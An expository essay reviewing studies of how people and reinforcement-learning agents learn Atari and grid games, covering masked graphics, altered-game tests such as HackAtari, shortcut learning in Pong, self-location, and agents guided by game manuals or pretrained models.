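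Whichever explanation is right, the similarity mask made the game harder for a learner with no knowledge of ladders. A harder visual problem could therefore explain some of the extra time people took on their own similarity version, but probably not all of it. In the larger game, hiding similarity and affordances together made people take 4.2 times as long as on the original, while the agent's time less than doubled.

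### How much five successful runs can show

For each version, Dubey and colleagues report the average of five training runs "that succeeded". Runs with different random starting points can end very differently, as the 66% success rate in *Doom* shows. If a mask made more runs fail, an average over the successful ones would leave out much of the mask's effect.

In an invented example, a run is equally likely to succeed at any moment until it does, and the researchers stop it after 10 million steps. If a mask doubles the average time to success from 4 million steps to 8 million, the share of runs that succeed falls from 92% to 71%, but the average among successful runs rises only from 3.1 million to 4 million. The number of failed runs would be more informative here than the average, just as the number of people who quit would be for the fully masked human game.

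The test is also weak because each version had only five runs. In a standard t-test on two groups of five, the averages must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to reach significance. If the standard deviation were 30% of the average, a masked version could look 40% slower without the difference being significant. The comparison can probably rule out a slowdown as large as the one people showed, since it detected a near doubling when similarity was hidden, but it can't establish that the other masks had no effect.

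Dubey and colleagues also measured the effect of each mask on people and on the agent in different games. People played the larger game, which was too hard for the agent. In the smaller game, people played only the original and one redrawn version. Giving them the agent's four masked versions would have been an easy improvement, because players finish that game in a minute or two.

Even with these weaknesses, the runs make it hard to attribute the difficulties people have when semantics or affordances are hidden to visual complexity alone. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if an agent had some of the missing knowledge.

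### Telling an agent where the objects are

Davidson and Lake (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent part of that knowledge. They started with Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements, and used the game *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding dangerous animals. Along with the screen, the network received eight maps showing where each type of object was, such as floes, fish or bears. The researchers computed these maps from the game's colours.

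After seven days of play at normal speed, the agent with maps averaged 14,277 points and the ordinary agent 9,748. An agent that received the maps without the screen did as well as the one with both. After the first day, however, all three had about 2,400 points. Davidson and Lake conclude that object information alone won't make an agent learn like a person.

The slow start makes sense because the maps separate bears from fish but don't show that bears are dangerous or that finishing the igloo matters. They also don't change how the agent explores. People who see a distinct object go and try it, which is how the object prior saved them time in the masking study. An agent given a map of the objects has no tendency to do this unless someone builds it in.

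The maps helped the agent generalise. At one point in *Frostbite* the background turns dark, and networks with maps recognised a finished igloo against it, while networks trained on pixels did not. When the researchers surrounded the player with far more edible fish than appear in normal play, the pixel networks lowered their estimate of future reward and the networks with maps raised it. An alien from *Space Invaders* raised the estimate when the researchers marked it as a fish and lowered it when they marked it as a crab.

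Erasing the map of the fish, which are worth bonus points, raised the median score of the agent that had only maps. Davidson and Lake suggest that the fish had been diverting it from completing levels. Even a correct belief that something brings reward can apparently distract a player from the larger aim.

*Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) combined object and affordance information with simple Q-learning, and the combination beat DQN in several small games. Both methods struggled on its version of an alien-shooting game, where DQN could not clear the first level.

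### Borrowing knowledge from a pretrained model

An agent can also draw on semantic knowledge from another model. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* used a vision-language model with about a billion parameters, which the researchers left unchanged. One of their tasks, DoorKey, resembles the key-and-door game that people played. The agent has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal square, and it earns a reward only when it reaches the goal.

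The agent played and stored its experience as usual. Meanwhile, the model labelled 32-frame clips "yes" or "no" according to whether they showed the goal being achieved. Training then favoured experiences from the "yes" clips, especially those for which the agent's value estimates were most wrong. On the largest grid, agents reached an average success rate of 92%. They reached 48% with ordinary prioritised replay, which considers only the errors in the value estimates, and 24% with random replay.

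The model's answers appear to reflect prior knowledge of keys and doors, although the question did not mention them. In a test on 2,000 clips, it answered "yes" to 185 in which the agent had not reached the goal. In 137 of these, the agent had picked up the key or opened the door. These 137 answers were wrong, but they indicated progress long before the reward could.

When the researchers replaced the objects in the model's frames with abstract patterns, performance fell to the level of ordinary prioritised replay. The advantage in this task therefore depended on recognisable pictures. The agent itself worked from a symbolic description of the grid, so it could not have been struggling with a cluttered screen, a possibility that Dubey and colleagues' control could only address indirectly.

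The agent could also tolerate many wrong labels. Success stayed at 100% when the researchers took the "yes" label from a quarter of the chosen clips and gave it to other clips at random, but it dropped to 40% when they did this to half of them. Agents that trained only on prioritised experience from the start never solved the task. The normal method begins with random samples and always draws at least half of each batch at random, so the agent still uses experience that the model misses. The random sampling serves the same purpose as leaving some probability on unlikely rules in Bayes' formula.

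### Changing a game after training

All the masking experiments so far test how a player or agent handles a version of a game it has not seen before. Dubey and colleagues' agent started each masked game untrained, so it had learned nothing that misleading graphics could contradict. Changing a game after a network has trained on one version tests what the network learned from that version.

In an early test of this kind, Pathak and colleagues trained the curiosity agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then ran it on later levels without further training. It covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, which is set in daylight like the first, but only 32 on the second, which is set at night. After further training on the second level, it reached 466. A new agent trained only on that level reached 456, even though it trained for more steps than the first agent had used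 on both levels combined. Experience from the first level was useful on the second, but only after the agent had practiced there.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested altered games on a much larger scale. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The original source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. *JAXtari* (2026) instead rebuilds the games in new code, so researchers can edit the rules directly.

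The researchers tested agents trained only on the original games, in most cases for 200 million frames, and did not let them learn from the altered versions. For comparison, 160 people completed the human study described earlier. After the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, eight or nine people remained per game.

The table gives scores on the original and altered versions of eight of the 15 games. PPO is a standard method that adjusts action probabilities directly, as A3C does. IMPALA uses a more elaborate network. SCoBots receive a list of objects and choose actions with a decision tree.

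| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent often stands still | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 16 → 17 |
| *Freeway*: cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 |
| *Boxing*: player turned red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 51 → 51 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turned red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 21 → 21 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
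| *River Raid*: shooting restricted | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,230 → 2,741 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: new maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 335 → 266 |

PPO outscored the average player on 12 of the 15 original games but on only two of the altered versions. IMPALA did the same on 12 of the originals and five of the altered versions. Some of the changes that hurt agents were tiny. For example, moving the shields in *Space Invaders* by three pixels, which people may not notice, lowered DQN's score by about 90%.

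### The shortcut in *Pong*

*Pong* is the clearest example of an agent scoring well by using the wrong information. Each side has a paddle and tries to hit a ball past the other. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle's height and return the ball by watching its opponent. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer in training.

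To expose the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Once the opponent's height no longer indicated where the ball was, PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. The change should have made the game easier, because a motionless opponent is often out of position for the next shot. Maps of the parts of the screen that influence such agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents had seemed to be following the ball.

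IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, so the shortcut isn't inevitable. SCoBots lost no points. But another agent that received a list of objects fell from 19 to −20, a larger drop than PPO's, presumably because the list made the opponent's position as easy to use as the ball's.

Object information solved the colour problems. When the player's figure in *Boxing* turned red, PPO lost nearly all its points, while most of the object-based agents kept theirs. This was partly because the software that located the objects still found the player, so the network received much the same input as before. Changes to a game's rules, however, caused large drops in these agents' scores in many games. SCoBots held up best overall, with drops of under 30% on nine of the 15 games, but their scores on the original games were often low, and they scored zero on both versions of *Kangaroo*.

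### Are the changes a fair test?

Delfosse and colleagues measure each change relative to a player's original score, after subtracting what random play would achieve:

change = [(altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original)] ÷ |original − random on original|

By this measure, PPO's performance on *Pong* fell by 85% and people's rose by 55%. The percentages don't show that PPO fell to roughly a beginner's level. Its new score, −15 points, was almost exactly what people had scored before the change. People were poor at *Pong* throughout and had plenty of room to improve.

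The choice of games also favoured people. For the human study, the researchers picked variations that they expected people to handle and that most agents had already played badly. But PPO improved from 31 to 39 on a second version of *Freeway* that also stops the cars, apparently at the edge of the screen. The change to *Asterix* raised even a random player's score from 219 to 2,063, so people's fifteenfold improvement in that game largely reflects more generous scoring.

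A more basic objection is that the agents' networks were frozen, while the people could keep learning. Each person played the altered version for 15 minutes, and the published score summarises all their attempts in that time. Someone who lost the first round because a change surprised them could do better in the second. The agents used the same network in every attempt and could remember only the last few frames.

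This objection doesn't matter much for the narrower claim that the agents relied on shortcuts. An agent that had learned to follow the ball wouldn't need more training to cope with a slower opponent. The frozen test is the right one for finding out what the network had learned, but it is a poor test of whether the agent could adapt, which is what the people were doing. The *Mario* agent's recovery on the night level shows that further training can make a large difference.

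Giving the agents the same 15 minutes as people would make the time limits equal, but it probably wouldn't help the agents much. At normal speed, 15 minutes is 54,000 frames, or 13,500 agent steps. The PPO agents collected 1,280 steps before each round of updates, so they would complete about ten rounds. To see how much people relied on learning, the researchers could instead compare the agents with each person's first attempt at the altered game.

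People also knew more about the task than the agents, which had only the score to go by. Before playing, people read a page describing the game's objective, scoring and controls. This matters in *Kangaroo*, where a mother kangaroo is trying to reach her joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the agents prioritized killing enemies over the rescue. PPO earned 13,525 points on the original game this way, almost thirty times the human score. With the monkeys removed, it scored nothing, even though the way to the joey was now safe.

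## Finding out which figure you control

Dubey and colleagues did not tell players which figure they controlled in the robot game. The robot was an easy guess, and pressing an arrow key would confirm it. When a game has no recognisable pictures, players can find out only by pressing keys. It helps to do this early, because most other rules concern the player's own figure. Knowing that fire kills on contact, for example, is of little use to someone who doesn't know which figure has to avoid it.

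*Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* treats finding the figure you control as a novice's first step, before working out what anything else on the screen is for. It cites De Freitas and colleagues' *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) for the view that this step distinguishes human-like learning from large-scale pattern matching.

A player can learn an enemy's patrol route by watching, but to find their own figure, they have to act and compare what moved with what they pressed. *A correlational analysis of multiagent sensorimotor interactions* (2017) illustrates the difference with two robot arms that moved at random. Points on the same arm moved in related ways, which was enough to tell the arms apart, but working out which points were controllable required comparing their motion with the motor commands.

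The agency prior is the expectation that some figures in a game pursue goals and that the player controls one of them.

### One key press, four squares

Suppose a screen shows four identical squares, A to D, and the player presses the left key. A and D move left, B moves up and C moves right. If the keys work as labelled, the player can rule out B and C. The player then presses the up key. A moves up and D moves down, so only A remains.

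If the computer moves each of the other three squares in one of four directions at random, each has a one in four chance of matching a press by accident. A single press rules out all three with a probability of (3/4)³, or 42%. Two presses rule out all three 82% of the time, and three presses 95%.

A player who suspects that the arrow keys are reversed can press the same key repeatedly and rule out any square that changes direction. This takes one extra press. Waiting also helps, because the computer probably controls any square that moves when nobody is pressing anything, unless the game has gravity or momentum.

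Unreliable controls weaken the evidence, so no single press can rule out a square. If the player's square follows the key press half the time and otherwise moves at random, it matches a press with probability 0.625, compared with 0.25 for each of the others. Bayes' rule then multiplies a square's probability by 2.5 for a match and by 0.5 for a mismatch, before rescaling all four to add up to 1. After the first press above, A and D would each have a probability of 42%, and B and C 8%.

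### People among identical circles

Kumar and Srinivasan (2014) put people in a similar position in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*. Sixteen volunteers used a joystick to steer one of eight yellow circles, identical except for their numbers, and tried to catch a blue circle before the other yellow circles did. Three of the other yellow circles also chased the blue one, and four moved at random.

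The computer blended the joystick's direction with the direction a good chaser would take, and varied the joystick's share from zero to full control. Each trial ended when a yellow circle caught the blue one. The players then said which circle they had been steering and rated from 0 to 8 how much they identified with it.

These players knew the goal and knew that they controlled one of the circles. The experiment therefore separates working out which circle you control from most other parts of task discovery, but it can't show whether people would expect to control a figure if nobody had told them.

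Kumar and Srinivasan combined the ratings with the number of correct choices into a single score. The score rose with the joystick's share of control when a rival made the catch, but that share made no significant difference when the player's own circle made it. They conclude that people judge their control mainly by whether they achieve their goal, and rely on how well the movement on screen matches their hand movements when they fail.

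The first experiment supports this only weakly. Players won only 22% of trials, or about three per person at each level of control, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The score also doesn't show how often people correctly identified the figure they controlled, because someone who was always right but gave ratings of 4 would score the same as someone who was right half the time and gave ratings of 8. But a second experiment, with 22 people and four circles, found the same pattern.

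The second experiment also looked at which circles people mistook for their own. The other circles were one computer-run chaser and two that moved at random. When the chaser made the catch, people were more likely to claim it as their own than to claim a random circle. This difference was not significant when the player's circle made the catch.

Kumar and Srinivasan take this as further evidence that people identify with whatever seems to achieve their goal. But a rival chaser also moves much as the player's joystick does, because both are heading for the blue circle. The random squares in the worked example matched one press in four, while a good chaser would match most of them. A chaser that caught the blue circle had probably taken a particularly direct path, so it is hard to tell whether players identified with it because it succeeded or because it moved as they did. Comparing the joystick's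 path with each circle's path, trial by trial, would help. Players could have tested which circle they controlled by briefly steering away from the blue one, though they might have lost the race.

### Seeing aims in movement

People can also pick out a chaser when they control nothing. *Intact animacy perception during chase detection in ASD*, a study of autism, showed people four identical discs for three seconds. Three wandered haphazardly, and the fourth, the "wolf", kept its heading within 15, 45 or 75 degrees of its target, which was one of the visible discs in trials with a chase and an invisible fifth disc in the rest. The wolf moved the same way in both, so to detect a chase people had to notice how its path related to another disc's.

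*Perceiving animacy from kinematics* explains why researchers turned to detection tests like this one. When people rate how alive or purposeful a shape looks, their answers mix what they see with what they reason out afterwards. Ratings and detection tests can also give different results. In *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, Kawabe (2025) found that the placement of an object's eyes made it seem more alive but didn't help people detect a chase.

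Some of these displays are close to games. In *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, ten people steered a "sheep" away from a wolf controlled by either a computer or another person, and viewers later tried to find the wolf in recordings. In other displays, people use a computer mouse to steer a green circle among figures that face in various directions. Earlier studies found that the direction the figures face affects how well people do, which might mean that people infer the figures' aims from it.

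Šimkovic and Träuble (2014) offer a simpler explanation in *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect*. People see the centre of such a figure as further forward than it is, in the direction the figure faces. This error changes how they steer, whether or not the figures seem to have intentions.

Chase detection is therefore better evidence for the agency prior than ratings or steering. But the experimenters ask people to look for a chase, so the results don't show that someone playing an unfamiliar game would look for one unprompted.

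### Action values without a self

An agent that learns only action values can play well without working out which figure it controls. It learns a value for each action given the whole screen, and nothing in the Q-learning update refers to a figure. If the agent's square always starts in the same corner, the agent can learn that "right" leads to reward on one screen and "up" on another, and win every time.

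This stops working when control can switch between figures that look the same. Suppose two identical squares stand on either side of a goal, the agent controls each equally often, and an attempt ends after one press. Pressing right moves the left square to the goal, and pressing left moves the right one. Each key leads to the reward half the time, so both values settle around 0.5 however long training lasts.

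Nobody could do better with a single key press. With a few more presses, a person could see which figure moves and then head for the goal. An agent could learn to do the same, but DQN's input makes this harder because it omits the agent's past actions. A network that also received its recent actions could learn this test from reward alone, without any part of it being labelled as a self.

Trained agents respond to the figure they control. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) fitted a simpler model to agents' choices and calculated how much each object on the screen contributed to those choices. In the paper's example frames from two games, the player's figure and the objects it was about to interact with contributed most. In *Breakout*, the top levels of the model's decision tree all concerned the paddle.

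The best action in *Breakout* depends on where the paddle is, so any good set of action values has to depend on it too, whether or not the agent represents the paddle as its own. The PPO agent in *Pong* relied heavily on a paddle it didn't control.

### An agent that locates itself

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a way to locate the figure it controls. They started with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and added a network that compares two successive frames and predicts which action the agent took between them. The curiosity agent's inverse model makes the same kind of prediction, but this network also shows which parts of the screen the prediction was based on.

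It divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid. Each cell produces its own guess at the action, and weights that add up to 1 determine how much each guess counts. Cells far from the controlled figure contain little information about the action, so training moves the weight towards the figure. The agent takes the cell with the most weight as its own position. In the four games that Choi and colleagues checked, this estimate was typically one or two cells off. The error grew when the agent reached a new room and soon shrank again.

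The agent uses its position to decide where to explore. The nth time it is in a situation, it earns a bonus of 1/√n, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. A situation consists of the agent's cell, the kind of room and the points collected so far. The points matter in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with 100 points in the first room has already picked up the key and has a reason to search the room again.

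The table gives the best average scores over 100 million steps for six of the eight games. Gains on the other two were small.

| Game | A2C | Bonus for unfamiliar screens | Bonus for new positions (estimated) | Bonus for new positions (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 13 | 412 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| *Freeway* | 7.2 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| *Frostbite* | 1,099 | 829 | 4,260 | 4,418 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,401 | 2,177 | 5,169 | 6,113 |
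| *Private Eye* | 574 | 276 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 31 | 204 | 1,100 |

In the first three games, the estimated positions worked about as well as the true positions read from the game's memory, but they worked much worse in the last two. Rewarding unfamiliar screens helped little. In *Freeway*, the passing cars constantly change the picture, so a new screen doesn't necessarily mean that the player's chicken has gone anywhere new.

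The position-based agents also kept track of rooms and points, which the screen-based agent did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of self-location. Choi and colleagues' method reached 11,618 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* after 500 million steps, using PPO in place of A2C. OpenAI's prediction-bonus agent did almost as well without a self-location mechanism, so self-location isn't essential.

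Choi and colleagues built in the assumption that the agent controls something with a definite place on the screen. Their scores show that this assumption is useful in Atari games, but the design suggests that people find the figure they control by a different method. The weights depend on what each cell looks like in the current frame, so the network learns what the controlled figure looks like. It would give four identical squares roughly equal weight, however differently they moved. If control switched to a figure that looked different, the network would need more training, whereas a person could find the new figure with a few key presses.

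### Language models and the controlled figure

*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) asked four small Qwen3 language models to locate the player's figure in simple maze games. The models received each maze as a grid of words such as "wall", "floor" and "exit". The smallest model failed completely. Larger ones named the exact cell more often, but their overall results were still poor. The task tested map reading, because the models answered from one static grid and could not try a move to see what responded.

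Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied a problem closer to that of the four squares. They had eight vision-language models, one at a time, control a robot in a simulated room with a mirror and up to six other robots. The model saw from the robot's viewpoint and could not see the robot's body directly. It had to work out which reflection followed its actions, then go to whichever of three cubes matched that robot's colour.

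Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right cube 71% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each did so 67% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and four of the other five models scored between 33% and 38%. Nearly all the models looked in the mirror in almost every attempt, so the weaker ones mostly failed to use what they saw.

The scores may overstate how well the better models identified themselves. Other robots could share the model's colour, in which case a model that picked the wrong reflection would still find the right cube. In a separate test with no mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right cube 52% of the time, apparently by guessing or using some unintended cue.

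A game can also let the player control more than one figure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two models, since overtaken by newer ones, played a puzzle with two target outlines and a second character that the player can switch to. Opus 4.7 thought that clicking teleported the character it was already controlling, an understandable mistake for a player who assumes there is only one figure to control. The mistake did no harm on the first level, which Opus finished in 37 actions. On the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing, it led Opus to plan to click on each target to fill it, and Opus never recovered. GPT-5.5 suggested that there was a second character to switch to but never acted on the idea.

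## Atari learning curves and the value of being told the rules

Masking experiments take information away from players. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), which preceded their work on block games, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues also gave some people extra information, by letting them read a game's manual or watch someone else play before their first attempt. They recorded how quickly people without this help learned four Atari games.

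### Fifteen minutes of play

The researchers recruited 127 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one game they had never played. Of these, 71 played *Frostbite*, an igloo-building game; 18 played *Venture*, a treasure hunt through dungeon rooms; 19 played *Amidar*, a maze game; and 19 played *Stargunner*, a shooting game. The researchers told players which keys worked (the arrows and the space bar) and advised them to work out the game's rules if they wanted to do well. Players earned $2 for at least 15 minutes of play, plus up to $2 more depending on their score.

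For comparison, the paper took DDQN's scores after 10, 25 and 200 million frames (46, 115 and 920 hours of play) from published training curves. It also used the scores of a professional game tester who had practised each game for two hours. The paper balanced its choice of games, with two on which fully trained DDQN outscores people, *Amidar* and *Stargunner*, and two on which people outscore it.

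People beat random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes they had passed DDQN's 46-hour and 115-hour scores on all four games, and on *Frostbite* and *Venture* they also passed its final score. They reached the tester's level within 15 minutes on every game except *Amidar*, where they were getting close. On *Amidar* and *Stargunner*, DDQN learned much more slowly than people but ended up playing better.

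The human curves look somewhat steeper than they should because they show each person's best score so far, which can never fall. Suppose a player learns nothing and every attempt is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1,000. The average attempt scores 500, but the best of nine attempts averages 900, so the curve rises without any learning. The tester's score is an average over many attempts, while a person needed only one attempt that good to be counted as reaching the tester's level. This bias is unlikely to account for a difference between a few minutes and 46 hours.

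### Comparing improvement at equal scores

Tsividis and colleagues call the 46-hour and 115-hour comparisons unfair, because people arrive with a working visual system and DDQN has to learn to see from scratch. So they also compared how fast people and DDQN were improving at the same score. If DDQN earns 1,000 points, it must already see well enough to earn them. If learning to see were its only handicap, it should improve about as fast as a person from that score on.

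In a hypothetical example, a person who goes from 500 to 1,500 points in 5 minutes gains 200 points a minute, while a network that needs 10 hours for the same improvement gains 1.7. The paper plots the logarithm of this rate for *Frostbite*, *Amidar* and *Stargunner*, and people improved faster than DDQN at each score compared. The plots omit *Venture* because people passed DDQN's early scores immediately.

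The comparison weakens but doesn't rule out the explanation that people learn faster only because they can already see. A network keeps adjusting its visual features throughout training, and later levels can look different, as when the background of *Frostbite* turns dark. Players with the same score may also know different amounts about the game. One might earn 1,000 points by hopping between floes without noticing the igloo, while another earns the same amount on the way to finishing it. The second player has discovered more of the task and is more likely to improve.

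### A manual, a video and blurred animals

For the experiments, the researchers used *Frostbite*, where people do especially well compared with DDQN. Three new groups played it under different conditions.

One group read the original instruction manual, which describes the goal and what most of the objects do, and answered a short questionnaire to check that they had understood it. Another watched a video of one person's game, which lasted 1 minute 26 seconds and scored better than 79% of the games in the first part of the study. A third group got no help and played a version in which the birds, fish, crabs and clams were blurred, so players could see that something was there but not what it was. The table gives each group's average score in their first game, with players from the first part of the study for comparison.

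| Condition | Players | Average first-game score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Animals blurred | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched a game | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Reading the manual raised the average score about fivefold. Nobody in this group had played the game before, so most of their advantage must have come from knowing what to do, not from practice at jumping between floes. Watching the video also helped and took only 86 seconds, whereas people without help needed about five minutes of play to reach scores of around 1,000.

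The manual may not be better than the video, however. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 704 points, with a margin of error of about 840.

Tsividis and colleagues argue that people use what they learn from watching a good player or reading a manual to build a mental model of how the game works. A manual contains no moves to copy, so the readers' results show that they could turn a description into play. The viewers' results don't show that they built a model, since they were different people and may well have copied the player's moves.

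Because the manual described the goal, the dangers and the scoring together, any one of them could account for most of the benefit. Giving separate groups only the goal or only the dangers would have shown which mattered most. The paper reports only the first game for the groups in the study, so it's unclear how long the advantage lasted.

### Why the blur made no clear difference

The blurred version produced a slightly higher average than the normal one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.663). Tsividis and colleagues had expected this. They believe that knowledge of particular things, such as birds or keys, has minimal effect on how fast people learn these games, and that more general expectations about objects and exploration matter much more. Yet in Dubey and colleagues' platform game, people took 2.4 times as long when the game hid what the objects were.

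Part of the conflict may be statistical. Based on the published intervals, the blur's true effect could be anything from a loss of about 215 points to a gain of about 340. If hiding meaning had divided scores by 2.4, matching its effect in the platform game, the average would have fallen from 356 to 148, a loss of 208. The *Frostbite* result is therefore just about compatible with an effect that large, although times and scores don't convert neatly into each other.

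The intervals are wide because the scores varied so much. Their width implies a standard deviation of about 800 points around an average of 356. Scores can't go below zero, so a few very high scores must account for much of the average. Medians would have been more informative. Scores also had little room to fall, since random play earns about 65 points.

The two studies also measured different things. A first-game score reflects what people can do in their first minute or two. Dubey and colleagues timed players until they finished, so their figures include every wrong turn. A blur that had little effect on the first game could still have made players take longer to understand the igloo.

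Players could also still recognise the most useful pictures, which were the water, the ice floes and the igloo. They could therefore guess that floes would hold them up, that falling in the water was bad and that the igloo was shelter. *Frostbite* with blurred animals is like a version of the platform game that hides the creature but leaves the key and the door recognisable.

The information that remained hidden was less useful. Tsividis and colleagues point out that a bird could be food or a threat, and that the birds in *Frostbite* push the player around, which real birds are too light to do. If players think a bird is as likely to help as to harm, they lose nothing useful when it is blurred. A key that opens a door and spikes that kill behave as people expect, so hiding those pictures removes useful information.

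Fish are an exception, because someone who thinks of them as food might guess they are worth points. But a player who runs into a blurred fish by accident sees the score go up at once. The platform game has no score, and touching the right object may produce no obvious benefit until much later.

Given these differences, the results conflict less than they seem to. Recognisable pictures should help most when the objects they show behave as they do in everyday life and the game gives little other feedback. The blur test is too narrow to show that knowledge of everyday objects hardly matters. A stronger test would also disguise the floes, the water and the igloo, and measure how long players take to complete their first igloo.

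### Advice from other players

People seldom learn a game alone. In *Avoiding frostbite*, a commentary that cites the *Frostbite* study, Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017) argue that machines meant to learn like people must be able to learn from others. They say language is particularly important because it conveys abstract information that a learner can't observe. The aim of a game is often such information, and an experienced player can explain it in one sentence.

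Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, tested the effect of advice in ten simple games made of coloured squares, in which players had to discover the rules and goals. Of 120 people, 40 played without help, 40 read a message from an earlier player, and 40 read a message from a computer model that had learned the game. Human advice cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25.

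Advice helped a great deal in a game where players had to find out which objects combine into new ones, and in one with hidden dangers. It helped least in games that mainly require fast reactions, such as those about shooting aliens or missiles. This is what we would expect if advice helps players work out what to do sooner, but they still need practice to do it well.

Of the messages people wrote, 88% described how the game worked, 74% how to lose and 64% how to win. Messages with detailed winning conditions were especially useful. In four of the games, players who had been warned about dangers died 37% to 67% less often.

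About one message in nine contained a mistake. One player read that some harmless green blocks were dangerous and avoided them for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times in that time. Bad advice works like a mistaken prior here, because it discourages players from trying the action that would show it was wrong.

### Agents that read the manual

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, gave learning agents the same kind of help, using the manuals that came with the original Atari games. An ordinary agent can't read, so their system converts the text into rewards:

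1. A language model extracts answers from the manual to questions such as what the objective is and what happens when the player hits a ghost.
2. A second language model uses those answers to decide whether a player who wants to win should hit each type of object.
3. During play, a program checks whether the player's figure is touching an object.
4. The agent gains 5 points of extra reward for touching something it should hit and loses 5 for touching something it shouldn't.

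In most of the tests, the agent received the same total score but only at the end of each game, so it could not see which events had earned points. With the manual, A2C's losing margin in *Tennis* fell from 23 points to 5, and its score in *Ms. Pac-Man* rose from 452 to 580. Agent57, a far more elaborate agent, improved from −23 to 0 in *Tennis* and from 708 to 1,000 in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The short description on Wikipedia worked as well as the official manual.

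Some of the other figures are less reliable. In *Breakout*, the manual raised A2C's score from 2 to 14, but a second table gives a three-run average of −4.5, which is impossible in that game.

When the agents could see the score as usual, the manual no longer improved their results, though Wu and colleagues write that it still sped up training. Their example is an Agent57 agent with the manual that matched an unaided agent's *Breakout* score in about 9,000 steps instead of a million. But the table with this figure is labelled as a test with the delayed score. Unaided agents scored only 2 in *Breakout* in that test, about the same as random play, so matching them quickly would not mean much.

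The researchers also supplied a good deal of knowledge themselves, taking the objects' positions from the game's memory in three of the four games. *Skiing* was the only game in which they ran the complete system from the screen image. It scored 60% better than random play but sometimes confused the skier with a tree. It still needed far less play than Agent57, which took 80 billion frames to master the game, or about 42 years at normal speed.

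*Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used handbook instructions to split ball games into components, which it gave to separate learning systems. The agent learned about as fast as people and eventually outscored them. Its success depended heavily on how well the components suited the game, and much of the credit therefore belongs to whoever chose them.

### What the score gives away

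The delayed-score tests show how much an agent normally learns from an Atari score. Each time the score rises, the agent learns that something it has just done counts towards success. It doesn't need to know that the aim of *Breakout* is to clear a wall, because every brick it breaks adds points. When Wu and colleagues provided only the final total, all four agents they tested on *Breakout* without a manual scored about 2.

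A visible score thus leaves less of the task to discover. The people in the *Frostbite* study also had this advantage, and their bonus depended on the score, but Dubey and colleagues' players had no score.

Agents often receive less detail about the score than the screen shows. Researchers commonly convert every change in score to −1, 0 or +1, as in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026). This makes it easier to use the same settings for games with very different scoring, but the agent then gets the same reward for an event worth 10 points as for one worth 500. A person who sees the score jump by 500 gets a strong hint about what matters in the game.

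Even a complete score can draw agents away from the main task, as the points for fish in *Frostbite* and monkeys in *Kangaroo* apparently did for some.

### What agents now learn in two hours

DDQN's 46 hours are no longer a fair measure of how quickly deep RL agents learn. Researchers now commonly use Atari 100k, a test that allows an agent 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. At four frames per step, this is 111 minutes of play per game, close to the professional tester's two hours of practice.

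*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called BBF that reached the tester's level on this test by one common measure, the average of the middle half of all scores. Across a wider set of 55 games, BBF played as well after two hours of practice as DQN did after about 256.

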